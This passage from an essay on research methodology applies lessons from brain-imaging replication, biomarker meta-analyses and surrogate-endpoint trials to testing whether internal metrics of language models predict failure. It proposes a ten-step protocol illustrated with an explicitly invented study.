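The objection is stronger for claims about differences between models, where each model is one respondent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds a multitrait-multimethod matrix from 25 models. With 25 respondents, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.69, even if the models are independent.

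## What biomarker research learned from failed replications

A typical brain imaging study also has about twenty-five participants. For years, neuroscientists used samples of that size to correlate brain scans with people's intelligence or mental health, and other teams could not reproduce many of the correlations. Medical researchers had the same trouble with biomarkers, which are measurements of blood, tissue or images that are supposed to predict disease. Researchers in both fields have since checked old correlations against much larger datasets.

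### Brain scans from 50,000 people

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how strong such correlations are. A brain-wide association study searches the whole brain for measurements that correlate with a trait across people. The team used three collections of scans with about 50,000 people in total, but most of their results come from 3,928 children aged nine or ten who had kept still enough in the scanner. For each child, they had the thickness of the brain's outer layer at many points and how closely activity in pairs of regions rose and fell together at rest. They correlated these measurements with 41 characteristics, such as test scores and psychiatric symptoms, which gave about 11 million correlations.

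The median absolute correlation was 0.01, and only 1% of the correlations were above 0.06. The largest one that held up in new data was 0.16. Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2.

Measurement noise explains little of this weakness. The connectivity measurements had a reliability of 0.48 and the cognitive test scores 0.90, so Spearman's correction raises the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.24.

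In a sample of 25 people, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation extends 0.52 in either direction. Marek and colleagues show that two samples of this size can support opposite conclusions about the same association. If the true correlation is 0.06, about 39% of studies with 25 people will find a negative one. Any correlation that reaches p < 0.05 in a study of this size will be at least 0.40 in magnitude, more than twice the largest correlation that replicated.

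They also estimated how often a significant result would be significant again in a second sample of the same size. They kept siblings in the same half of the data, much as group-wise cross-validation keeps attempts at one prompt together. About 5% of results replicated with fewer than 500 people per sample, and 25% replicated with 1,964. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their value in the full sample.

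Correcting for multiple comparisons made replication even less likely. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people without a correction and 9,500 with one. In a smaller study, only correlations greatly inflated by chance can pass the stricter threshold, a problem Yarkoni described in 2009.

### The dispute over multivariate prediction

Researchers can also combine many brain measurements into one prediction, as a probe does with activations. Marek and colleagues trained models to do this, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.46 with the trait in the people used for training, but only 0.17 in other people. The best prediction reached 0.39 in new data, compared with at most 0.16 for any single measurement.

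Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was not a valid estimate because the model had been scored on its own training data. In their analysis, this procedure gave a correlation of about 0.5 even when they shuffled the trait among people. Cross-validation removed the inflation. When they also used a different prediction algorithm, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough to replicate the results for five of six traits. Their data came from about 1,000 young adults, all scanned on the same machine, and they warned against generalising too far.

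In a reply to this comment, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran Spisak and colleagues' code on 64 associations in the children's data, which came from 21 sites and a more diverse population. With 1,000 people for training, 31% of the associations replicated, compared with 14% for 500 people and none for 75. The strongest association replicated with 200 people for training and 200 for testing, but its predictions were about 40% less accurate than in the young adults. They also pointed out that the six traits were age and five cognitive scores that correlate with one another, so success on those five is weak evidence about traits such as depression.

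Both sides agree that strong associations need fewer participants. Spisak and colleagues showed that requiring thousands of participants for every association is too strict for the strongest ones, but a researcher starting a new study doesn't know whether the association is that strong. The reply is a better guide to what to expect when nobody has selected the promising associations beforehand.

The reply also describes a limit of cross-validation. In a competition to detect autism from brain scans, cross-validated scores kept improving the longer researchers worked with the data. Yet the models with the best cross-validated scores did worse on data that the organisers had held back. Researchers had used the cross-validation results to decide what to try next, so the scores were no longer an independent test of the models.

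Testing a fixed prediction takes far fewer people than building one. *Reports of the death of brain-behavior associations have been greatly exaggerated* (2023) drew on the same study of children and found that some patterns from scans taken during a memory task were reproducible with only 42 people in the replication sample. That is plausible for a strong association, since the power formula used earlier for models gives a sample of about 49 people for testing a fixed prediction with a true correlation of 0.39. But 42 people would not have been enough to find the pattern among thousands of brain measurements.

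### Getting a stronger signal from fewer people

*Brain-behavior correlations* (2022), a comment on the original paper, describes two ways forward: collect larger samples, or design studies that produce larger effects.

*How to establish robust brain–behavior relationships without thousands of individuals* (Rosenberg and Finn, 2022) favours testing the same relationship in several ways. Its best example is a pattern of brain connectivity that predicts how well people sustain attention. The pattern does so in independent datasets, varies within one person as their attention changes over minutes, days and months, and responds to drugs that affect attention. A chance correlation in the first dataset would be unlikely to pass all of these tests, even if each involved few people.

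They also recommend scanning people during a relevant task. Cardiologists put patients on a treadmill to look for abnormal heart rhythms, whereas most large brain datasets consist of scans of people at rest. The equivalent for a language model is to use prompts near the limit of its ability, because prompts it always answers correctly produce no failures to predict.

The choice of participants also affects replicability. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) found that replicating the relation between age and grey matter volume took about 200 people when most were near the middle of the sample's age range, but fewer than 100 when the researchers chose mostly younger and older people. The wider range of ages makes the trend easier to detect, even though grey matter shrinks no faster with age in that sample. David's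 study of early reasoning tokens similarly used prompts from only the easiest and hardest levels. This is a good way to find out whether a relation exists, but the resulting AUROC will be higher than it would be on an ordinary mix of prompts.

Scanning the same people again can increase or decrease the measured effect. Across 63 datasets, Kang and colleagues found that age had a much larger standardised effect on grey matter in studies with repeated scans (0.39) than in studies with one scan per person (0.08). But when they related children's grey matter to traits such as cognitive scores, adding the later scans usually made the effect smaller. Grey matter and scores both varied between children, but changes in one child's score had little to do with changes in that child's brain. Standard analyses fit a single coefficient to differences between children and changes within each child, which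 gives a weighted average that depends on the study design. Kang and colleagues recommend estimating the between-child and within-child effects separately, as the mixed-effects model for attempts and prompts did with β and γ.

### What became of famous biomarkers

Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011), in *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers*, followed up 35 associations between a biomarker and a disease or its outcome. Each came from a paper with more than 400 citations, and each had later been the subject of a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They compared the famous result with the meta-analysis and with the largest single study in it. These are five of their relative risks, where 2 means roughly that people with the marker have the outcome twice as often as people without it, and 1 means no relation:

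| Marker and outcome | Highly cited study | Largest study | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High homocysteine, vascular disease | 27.7 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| BRCA1 mutation, colon cancer | 4.11 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Lymphotoxin gene variant, heart attack | 1.78 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| CFH gene variant, age-related loss of vision | 2.41 | 2.05 | 2.43 |
| Prothrombin gene variant, blood clots in veins | 2.76 | 3.45 | 3.17 |

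The estimate of 27.7 came from 150 people and had a 95% interval from 3.2 to 240. The last two rows show that some famous biomarkers held up well.

In 30 of the 35 cases, the highly cited study reported a stronger effect than the largest study. In three cases the highly cited study was also the largest, and in only two did the largest study report a stronger effect. Fifteen of the associations were statistically significant in the largest study, and only seven of those had a relative risk above 1.37.

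The two results differed by more than chance could easily explain in only nine cases. But chance alone would make the famous study's result higher about as often as lower, and it was higher in 30 of 32 comparisons.

Part of the explanation is that readers mostly cited the striking result rather than the more precise one. The highly cited papers had a median of 645 citations, compared with 79 for the largest studies. Ioannidis and Panagiotou chose papers for being highly cited, which limits what their comparison shows about biomarker research in general, since less cited papers may have exaggerated less.

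*Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, a wider survey, suggests that the problem isn't confined to famous papers. It compares the first study of an association in psychiatry, neurology and other areas of medicine with later meta-analyses. Even among the 256 significant first results that the meta-analyses confirmed as real and in the right direction, 59% had overstated the effect by more than half, and 38% had more than doubled it.

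### The winner's curse in numbers

Estimates that are reported only if they pass a threshold are too high on average, even when every researcher is careful. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the object's value.

Suppose an internal metric has a true correlation of 0.20 with failure rates. A hundred laboratories each test it on 30 new prompts, with the metric locked in advance, and publish only if p < 0.05. This requires a correlation of at least 0.36. On Fisher's scale, the true value is 0.203, the standard error is 0.192 and the threshold is 0.377, so the chance of passing is

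P[Z > (0.377 − 0.203)/0.192] = 18%

About 18 laboratories publish, and their correlations average about 0.45, more than twice the true value. Readers see 18 studies that agree with one another. A meta-analysis of them gives a narrow interval, about 0.37 to 0.52, that doesn't contain the true value. Pooling more studies of this kind would narrow the interval further without correcting the overestimate.

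Suppose another team plans a replication and uses the published correlation of 0.45 to choose its sample size. The team calculates that 36 prompts will give an 80% chance of a significant result. Because the true correlation is 0.20, the actual chance is 21%, and the team will probably report a "failed replication" of a real effect. It would have needed about 194 prompts for an 80% chance.

If each of the original laboratories had used 300 prompts, about 94 would have reached significance, with an average correlation of 0.21. A large sample prevents most of the bias because nearly every study reaches significance. Publishing every result would remove the bias at any sample size.

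In 2007, Ioannidis and two colleagues published a survey titled *Almost all articles on cancer prognostic markers report statistically significant results*.

### A marker that improved while patients died

Even a real, strong and correctly measured correlation can mislead someone who acts on it. Waiting for patients to die or recover makes clinical trials slow, so researchers often look for a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that can stand in for the outcome when they judge a treatment.

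In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping they would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then assigned the patient at random to that drug or a placebo.

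NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The trial's organisers had already stopped giving both drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these irregular heartbeats does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

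Patients with extra beats were at higher risk, but that correlation came from comparing different patients. It didn't show what would happen to a patient whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug. The drugs may have left the underlying heart damage unchanged while adding a new danger. An engineer who finds that high entropy predicts failure and then trains a model to have low entropy takes the same kind of risk, because the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

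### Separating patients from treatments

In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) turned this distinction into two measurable quantities. An earlier approach, by the statistician Ross Prentice, required a treatment to have no effect on the outcome once the analysis accounts for the surrogate. This is hard to establish because failing to find a remaining effect doesn't prove there is none. A related measure, the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, can exceed 100%, and was 134% in two trials of treatments for ovarian cancer.

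Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues instead model the surrogate S and the true outcome T together, using data from several trials:

S = μ_S,i + α_i Z + ε_S

T = μ_T,i + β_i Z + ε_T

Here i is the trial, and Z is 1 for patients who received the new treatment and 0 for the others. α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and β_i is its effect on the outcome. The correlation between the error terms ε_S and ε_T is the individual-level association, which describes whether patients with worse surrogate values than others in the same trial and treatment group also have worse outcomes. The correlation between α_i and β_i across trials is the trial-level association, which describes whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

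One large trial can measure the individual-level association precisely but leave the relationship between treatment effects almost unknown. In a trial for a disease that destroys eyesight, patients' change in vision after six months correlated at 0.74 with their change after a year (interval 0.68 to 0.81). But the ratio of the treatment's effect at one year to its effect at six months, β/α, had an interval from −0.46 to 3.49. That range includes both negative and positive values, so the effect at six months did not usefully indicate even the direction of the effect at one year.

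*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) reports that patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. But across trials, a treatment's effect on the share of patients whose tumours shrank was very poorly correlated with its effect on survival. Shrinkage would help a doctor estimate how long a patient will live, but it's a poor surrogate for survival when deciding whether to approve a drug.

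They also analysed ten trials for advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients, using the time until the cancer grew or the patient died as the surrogate for survival. The individual-level correlation was 0.82 and the trial-level correlation was 0.99, but much of the 0.99 came from one trial of 150 patients with unusually large effects. Without that trial, the trial-level correlation was 0.74, with an approximate interval from 0.44 to just above 1. They found no fault in the trial that would justify leaving it out. The trial-level correlation was less precise than the individual-level one because it was based on only ten data points, rather than on about three thousand patients.

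The two levels apply to language models if we treat an attempt as a patient and a change to the model as a treatment, such as new training data, a different sampling setting or an intervention on the activations.

| Level | Evidence from models | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Attempts with a worse metric fail more often than other attempts by the same version of the model | Which attempts to check or discard |
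| Trial | Changes that improve the metric more also reduce the failure rate more | Which changes to the model to keep |

Zenn and Geiping found that response probability usually predicted correctness across prompts, but sampling settings that raised this probability did not reliably raise accuracy.

An ordinary correlation across models compares their average metric with their average failure rate (μ_S and μ_T in the equations above). A common cause such as capability can affect both, so the correlation isn't trial-level evidence. Chou and colleagues' comparison of older and newer weights for the same architecture is closer to the medical design because it relates a change in the metric to a change in performance.

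Even good trial-level evidence may not extend to a new kind of treatment. The colorectal trials had tested drugs that kill dividing cells, and Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues recommended checking the relation again for newer drugs that work differently. Likewise, a metric that tracked the benefit of several fine-tuning datasets might not track the benefit of reinforcement learning. The evidence is least likely to extend to training directly against the metric, because that rewards any change that improves the metric, even one that has no effect on failures.

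### Checklists, phases and locked tests

Cancer researchers responded to unreliable biomarkers with rules about what to report and what to test. *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)* (2005), by McShane, Altman and colleagues, lists 20 items that a paper should include. The items include how the researchers selected patients, how many patients had the outcome, which variables they considered, how they chose any cut-off, and how the marker performs alongside standard predictors. Readers can then see how extensively the researchers searched for an association and whether the marker adds anything to what doctors already know.

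Researchers can easily neglect to adjust for other predictors. Of the 35 highly cited studies that Ioannidis and Panagiotou examined, 15 did not adjust for any other variables, and only seven adjusted for other biomarkers. A study of an internal metric has the same gap if it lacks a prompt-only baseline.

The REMARK checklist improved reporting less than its authors hoped. Six years after it appeared, Ioannidis and Panagiotou still found it hard to judge the quality of biomarker studies because papers left out so much about their methods. Sekula and colleagues (2017) compared papers from before and after REMARK and found that reporting had improved only slightly. Papers that cited the checklist reported hardly more than papers that didn't. Journals might improve reporting more by requiring authors to submit the completed checklist than by recommending it, but complete reporting can't make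 up for having too few patients in a study.

Pepe and colleagues (2001), in *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, had proposed an order for the tests themselves:

1. Look for candidate markers by comparing tumours with healthy tissue.
2. Check that a practical test can tell people who have cancer from people who don't.
3. Use stored samples from people who later developed cancer to see whether the marker was present before doctors found the disease.
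4. Screen people and follow up the positive results, to learn what the test finds and how many false alarms it causes.
5. Find out whether screening reduces deaths.

Most studies of internal metrics test only whether a metric can distinguish finished failures from finished successes. De Negri and colleagues also checked whether a monitor's first alarm came before the model began to loop, which is the equivalent of testing stored samples in biomarker research. A high AUROC doesn't show whether a monitor reduces the number of bad answers that reach users by enough to justify the good answers it blocks.

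In 2006, a team at Duke University published patterns of gene activity that were supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient, and Duke soon began clinical trials that used such patterns to choose treatments. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at another cancer centre, tried to reproduce the results from the public data. They found gene lists shifted by one row and samples with the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" swapped. Doctors who followed a predictor built on swapped labels would choose the drug least likely to help. Duke ended the trials in 2010, and journals retracted several of the papers. Federal investigators later found that one of the researchers had falsified data.

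*Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a US Institute of Medicine report, recommended that researchers lock the entire computational procedure, release their data and code, and confirm the result on independent samples before using a test to direct treatment. Locking the procedure would not have corrected the swapped labels, but the locked predictor would have failed on new patients, and nobody could have adjusted it afterwards to hide the failure.

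### What is different about language models

Some effects in language models are much stronger than those in brain imaging. If scores are normally distributed and half of the attempts fail, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51, which 28 independent attempts can detect with 80% power. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09, which takes about 1,000 attempts to detect with the same power. Many papers report pooled AUROCs near 0.80, but Bulut's best within-prompt AUROC for a probe trained across problems was 0.556. Testing claims about single attempts can therefore require samples as large as those Marek and colleagues recommend for brain imaging.

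Collecting such samples is far easier with models. Brain scans cost about $1,000 an hour, and neuroscientists have to choose between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured this trade-off. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, predictions of a cognitive score correlated at 0.33 with the real score. Scanning 700 people raised the correlation to 0.45, while scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40. Yet 30-minute scans were the best value on average, because recruiting each new person also costs money.

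When testing a language model, adding a new prompt takes almost no work if a benchmark supplies both the prompt and the answer. Researchers who want to make claims about prompts in general should then mostly add new prompts rather than repeat the same ones. If an expert has to write and check each answer, extra attempts at the same prompts become more worthwhile. Within-prompt comparisons need several attempts per prompt in either case.

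Rosenberg and Finn worry that discounting smaller studies could stifle new ideas, because few groups besides large consortia can collect samples in the thousands. This concern is weak for a study of prompts but stronger for comparisons across models, because the number of independently trained model families is limited.

External validation matters as much in studies of models as in studies of people. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues report that predictions trained on white Americans worked poorly for African Americans, and vice versa. They also warn that repeatedly subsampling one dataset, as both sides of the dispute did, overestimates how well a result will replicate in a new one. Testing on a random split of one benchmark has the same weakness. A stricter test uses prompts from a different source, or another model with the same kind of metric.

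Full access to the network removes some obstacles. Activations at the end of a prompt are the same each time the same prompt is run, apart from small numerical differences, so a metric computed from them has almost no measurement noise. Connectivity in the children's brains, by comparison, had a reliability of 0.48. Anyone with the weights can also recompute a published metric exactly. To allow the same in brain research, Rosenberg and Finn recommend that researchers share their fitted models, since a published model is in effect locked.

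The largest advantage AI researchers have over medical researchers is that they can change a model's internals directly and run the same prompts with and without the change. A medical team needs years and hundreds of patients for one trial, while an AI researcher can test dozens of interventions on thousands of attempts. This makes it realistic to estimate a trial-level association for an internal metric. Pushing the activations the same distance in a random direction can serve as the placebo, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. The interventions also need to differ in kind, since testing twenty strengths of the same push is like testing twenty doses of one drug.

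## A protocol for testing whether an internal metric predicts failure

Researchers can combine the remedies for these pitfalls into one protocol. The order of the steps matters, because a researcher who picks a baseline or a failure label after seeing the test results can pick the one that makes the metric look best.

Most of these rules come from published proposals, some written for studies of brain scans or for benchmarks. "Inferred" marks a rule, or part of one, that follows from the evidence but that no cited source proposes.

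1. **State the claim and its unit of analysis.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state the scope of a claim. Naming the unit (attempt, prompt or model) is inferred.
2. **Estimate reliability.** Van der Ben and colleagues propose this for interpretability scores. Doing the same for failure rates is inferred. Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating the smallest effect a study could detect, and cancelling the run if no affordable sample is large enough.
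3. **Lock the metric.** Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose two time-stamped forms. Researchers complete the first before training, to fix the outcome, the data and the measure of success. They complete the second before testing, to describe the finished predictor and declare any earlier use of the test data.
4. **Fix the baselines and the smallest gain that matters.** Bulut proposes a question-only baseline when there is no within-problem test. Setting a minimum gain is inferred.
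5. **Check that the failure label is independent of the metric.** Ilia and Aziz advise validating a judge model on the task at hand. Listing everything that the metric and the label share is inferred.
6. **Sample several attempts per prompt.** Bulut's within-problem test requires this. Choosing the number from the reliability estimates is inferred.
7. **Report within-prompt and between-prompt results separately.** Kang and colleagues propose the equivalent for repeated brain scans. Applying it to attempts is inferred from the way a pooled AUROC splits.
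8. **Cluster the uncertainty.** Miller proposes this for related questions. Treating a model family as a cluster is inferred.
9. **Test on new prompts and new model families.** Kriegeskorte and colleagues propose independent test data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on the first suitable model released after the researchers register their plan. Requiring a new family is inferred.
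10. **Publish all attempts and all metrics tried.** Bulut encourages researchers to release failed attempts along with successful ones. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing a study. Extending this to metrics is inferred.

### An invented study from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team gives 200 mathematics questions to 12 models, three from each of four families, and samples 25 attempts per question from each model, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A judge model labels the failures.

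The team's metric, "drift", measures how far a model's activations move during the first 100 tokens of a response. They try 40 versions, using ten layers and four formulas. For each model, they sort the attempts into ten bins by drift and correlate average drift with the failure rate. The best version has an average correlation of 0.97, and the team writes in the draft abstract that drift detects failing attempts early.

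The team then applies the protocol, and each step builds on the ones before:

| Step | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Correlates attempts instead of bins, because the abstract is about attempts | 0.97 falls to 0.32 |
| 2. Reliability | Finds a reliability of 0.96 for each question's average drift and failure rate | 0.32, and noise in these averages is not a serious limit |
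| 3. Locking | Chooses the version on 100 questions and nine models from three families, then tests those models on the other 100 questions | 0.29 |
| 4. Baseline | Trains a predictor on the wording and length of the first 100 questions | Drift 0.29, baseline 0.32 |
| 5. Label | Replaces the judge, which tended to fail long answers, with a program that checks the final answer | 0.24 |
| 6–7. Attempts and levels | Uses the 25 attempts to separate the two associations | 0.02 within questions, 0.46 between them |
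| 8. Clustering | Controls the 0.46 for the baseline, then resamples whole questions | 0.27, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.40 |
| 9. New family | Repeats the test on the three models set aside | 0.15, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.30 |
| 10. Publication | Releases the test results of all 40 versions | From −0.02 to 0.31 |

Half of the variance in both drift and failure lies between questions, so the 0.24 splits into

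0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.24

Almost all of it comes from differences between questions. The baseline correlates 0.45 with the questions' failure rates and 0.60 with drift. Controlling for it therefore gives

(0.46 − 0.60 × 0.45) / √[(1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.45²)] = 0.27

Treating the 900 combinations of nine models and 100 questions as independent would give an interval of 0.21 to 0.33. The clustered interval is wider because all nine models answered the same questions.

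Within questions, drift has an AUROC of 0.51 (interval 0.50 to 0.52). The team had decided in advance that an AUROC below 0.55 would be useless for choosing between attempts, so they can conclude that drift is not useful for this on average.

The team also wanted to claim that models with more drift fail more often. Across the 12 models, average drift and failure rate correlate at 0.80. If the models were independent, the interval would be 0.42 to 0.94. If the intraclass correlation within families is 0.8 for both quantities, the 12 models provide about as much information as five, and the interval widens to −0.20 to 0.98. This interval includes zero, so the team has to drop the claim.

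The abstract can now say:

On 100 new questions from one mathematics benchmark, drift helped predict which questions nine models failed more often, beyond what the questions' wording and length predicted (partial correlation 0.27, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.40). It did not usefully predict which attempts at a question would fail (AUROC 0.51, 0.50 to 0.52).

The next sentence should report the uncertain result in the fourth family. Even the remaining claim doesn't show that drift reveals anything about the model's reasoning, since activations at the end of the question might predict the failure rate just as well. Testing that would require another baseline.

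The minimum evidence depends on the claim. These minimums are inferred:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| An attempt is going wrong | On new prompts, the metric separates failed from successful attempts at the same prompt, and the interval clustered by prompt excludes 0.5. For an early warning, the metric uses only text written before the failure. |
| A prompt is hard for a model | The metric predicts failure rates on new prompts, and its gain over a strong prompt-only baseline has an interval that excludes zero. |
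| One model fails more than another | The correlation holds across many model families after controlling for capability, and the interval that treats families as clusters excludes zero. |

### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting the data. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drew up questions for such plans in language research and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before any results exist. A NeurIPS workshop tried this format in 2020, according to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026). *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI publication venues do not require preregistration.

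Vaccaro's simulation shows how much choice an analysis plan takes away from researchers. It used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether language models' estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher without a plan could have reported three models that agreed and called the result robust.

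The best evidence that preregistration works comes from psychology. Vaccaro cites studies finding that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

The evidence from machine learning is thinner. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their forms to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The forms made several students commit to choices they would probably have left open. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data, so filling in the form had not taught those three why it mattered.

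Thomas and colleagues tested their own proposal on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, 17 of 23 false results on one model did not appear on the next model. In the other, 32 of 44 did not. These totals include a preregistered test. Fourteen of the models came out before the researchers registered their plan, and six came out after. Six of the seven false results on the preceding model did not appear on the first model released after registration.

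In the second task, 27% of false results carried over to the next model. The published table shows false results in 24% of all valid combinations, so finding one on the current model barely helped a researcher find one on the next. That is encouraging, but a result counted as false even if it was only 3 percentage points too high on 100 items, so many of these results may have been noise. False results from a prompt that strongly biases every model would carry over more often.

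Testing an internal metric this way is harder because researchers need the new model's weights. Thomas and colleagues calculated that the median wait for a new model from four large companies was about ten days, but those companies mostly keep their weights private. The new model may also have a different number of layers. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that a plan could specify the selection procedure instead of fixed settings, so researchers could register how they will choose the layer. They would still need new prompts, because a chance match between a metric and a set of hard questions could reappear in the next model.

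Plans also need enforcement. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* had a program meant to act as a preregistration gate, but a later check found no evidence that it had ever run. Preregistration also can't catch every kind of error. Reblitz-Richardson's research programme kept dated amendments to its plans and a ledger of every published number, but one of its papers still reported a 7- to 15-fold difference between late and early layers that shrank to about twofold after a correction for the scale of the activations. A fresh reading of the ledger caught the mistake only after publication.

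### Checklists and code audits

Checklists are much more common than preregistration. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences. Papers with a checklist appeared to report eight of ten items more often than 50 papers from before it existed. But the earlier figures came from people reading the papers, and the later ones came from researchers' own answers, which can be too generous. At NeurIPS 2019, researchers said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer reported that code was provided for only 27.7%.

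Many researchers fill in checklists carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 checklist answers from the EMNLP 2025 conference in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor or in bad faith, and found that 6% of checklists contradicted themselves. The checklist includes a question about whether a result comes from a single run, an average or a maximum, but none about what each data point represents. The team with the 0.97 could therefore have answered every question honestly without revealing the problem.

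Some conferences now check the code itself. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent that examined 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for a correction or clarification, and the conference eventually closed all of them, although some results remained only partly reproduced. Audits like this find missing code and mismatched numbers, but an audit of the invented study would have reproduced the 0.97 exactly. As Vaccaro points out, rerunning the final code doesn't reveal the versions that the researchers tried and abandoned.

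### Would stricter standards stifle exploration or cost too much?

Many discoveries start with an unexpected observation, which nobody can preregister. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework for this reason. Vaccaro would let researchers explore as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a separate study. The 40 versions of drift would be acceptable in an exploratory paper that reported all 40 and did not present 0.97 as an estimate of predictive strength. The objection is stronger if reviewers reject papers for being exploratory. An analysis plan can't prevent that, so journals and conferences would have to.

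The work required depends on the claim. Most of the statistical corrections reuse data that researchers already have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that bootstrapping can reuse saved activations, and that some comparisons with altered networks need only one extra pass through the model. Bulut's tests on public data required no new responses. Reblitz-Richardson used saved data to calculate that a larger run on Llama could not settle the question, and so avoided running it.

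Sampling repeated attempts takes more compute, but the invented study needs 25 attempts per question only for the within-question test. With five per question, the failure rates would still have a reliability of 0.83, and the study would need 12,000 attempts instead of 60,000. It is harder to cut back on human labels and independent model families. Researchers who can't get enough of them can make a narrower claim.

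Vaccaro considers the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that cheap experiments need it more because researchers can try hundreds of versions without anyone noticing. This argument is convincing for internal metrics, since researchers can compute thousands of candidate metrics from one saved set of activations.

### Does a useful predictor need an explanation?

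An engineer who wants to catch bad answers may reasonably not care why a metric works, and none of the ten steps requires an explanation. An engineer who routes hard questions to a larger model can also skip the within-prompt test.

The other checks still matter in practice. If question length predicts failure equally well, the engineer doesn't need to read activations. If the judge is biased against long answers, the monitor will block good answers for being long. Without a test on new prompts, the engineer can't estimate how many future failures the monitor will catch.

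### What an intervention settles about prediction

A well-controlled experiment that changes a model's activations shows whether that particular change affects how often the model fails on the tested prompts. Someone who wants to reduce failures by changing the model needs this evidence, which a correlation can't provide.

But a monitor reads the metric without changing it, so its accuracy depends on how the metric varies naturally. Suppose that raising a metric by one standard deviation increases the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. If attempts at the same prompt differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, this variation changes the chance of failure by about one point. For a failure rate near 50%, the within-prompt correlation is

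(10 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.02

The metric measures a real cause of failure but is almost useless for picking out bad attempts.

Conversely, Bulut notes that signals that predict correctness can be causally inert, meaning that changing them does not change the outcome. Such a signal could still warn of failures. A component may still be involved in the failure even if switching it off has no effect, because other parts of the network can compensate.

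Interventions also need controls. Reblitz-Richardson reported that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction associated with harm switched 23% of replies between compliance and refusal. Without a comparison, this looked like evidence that the harm direction had a specific effect on refusal. A later test compared it with 20 random directions, using the same two push sizes for each. The harm direction switched no replies at either size, while some random directions switched more than half.
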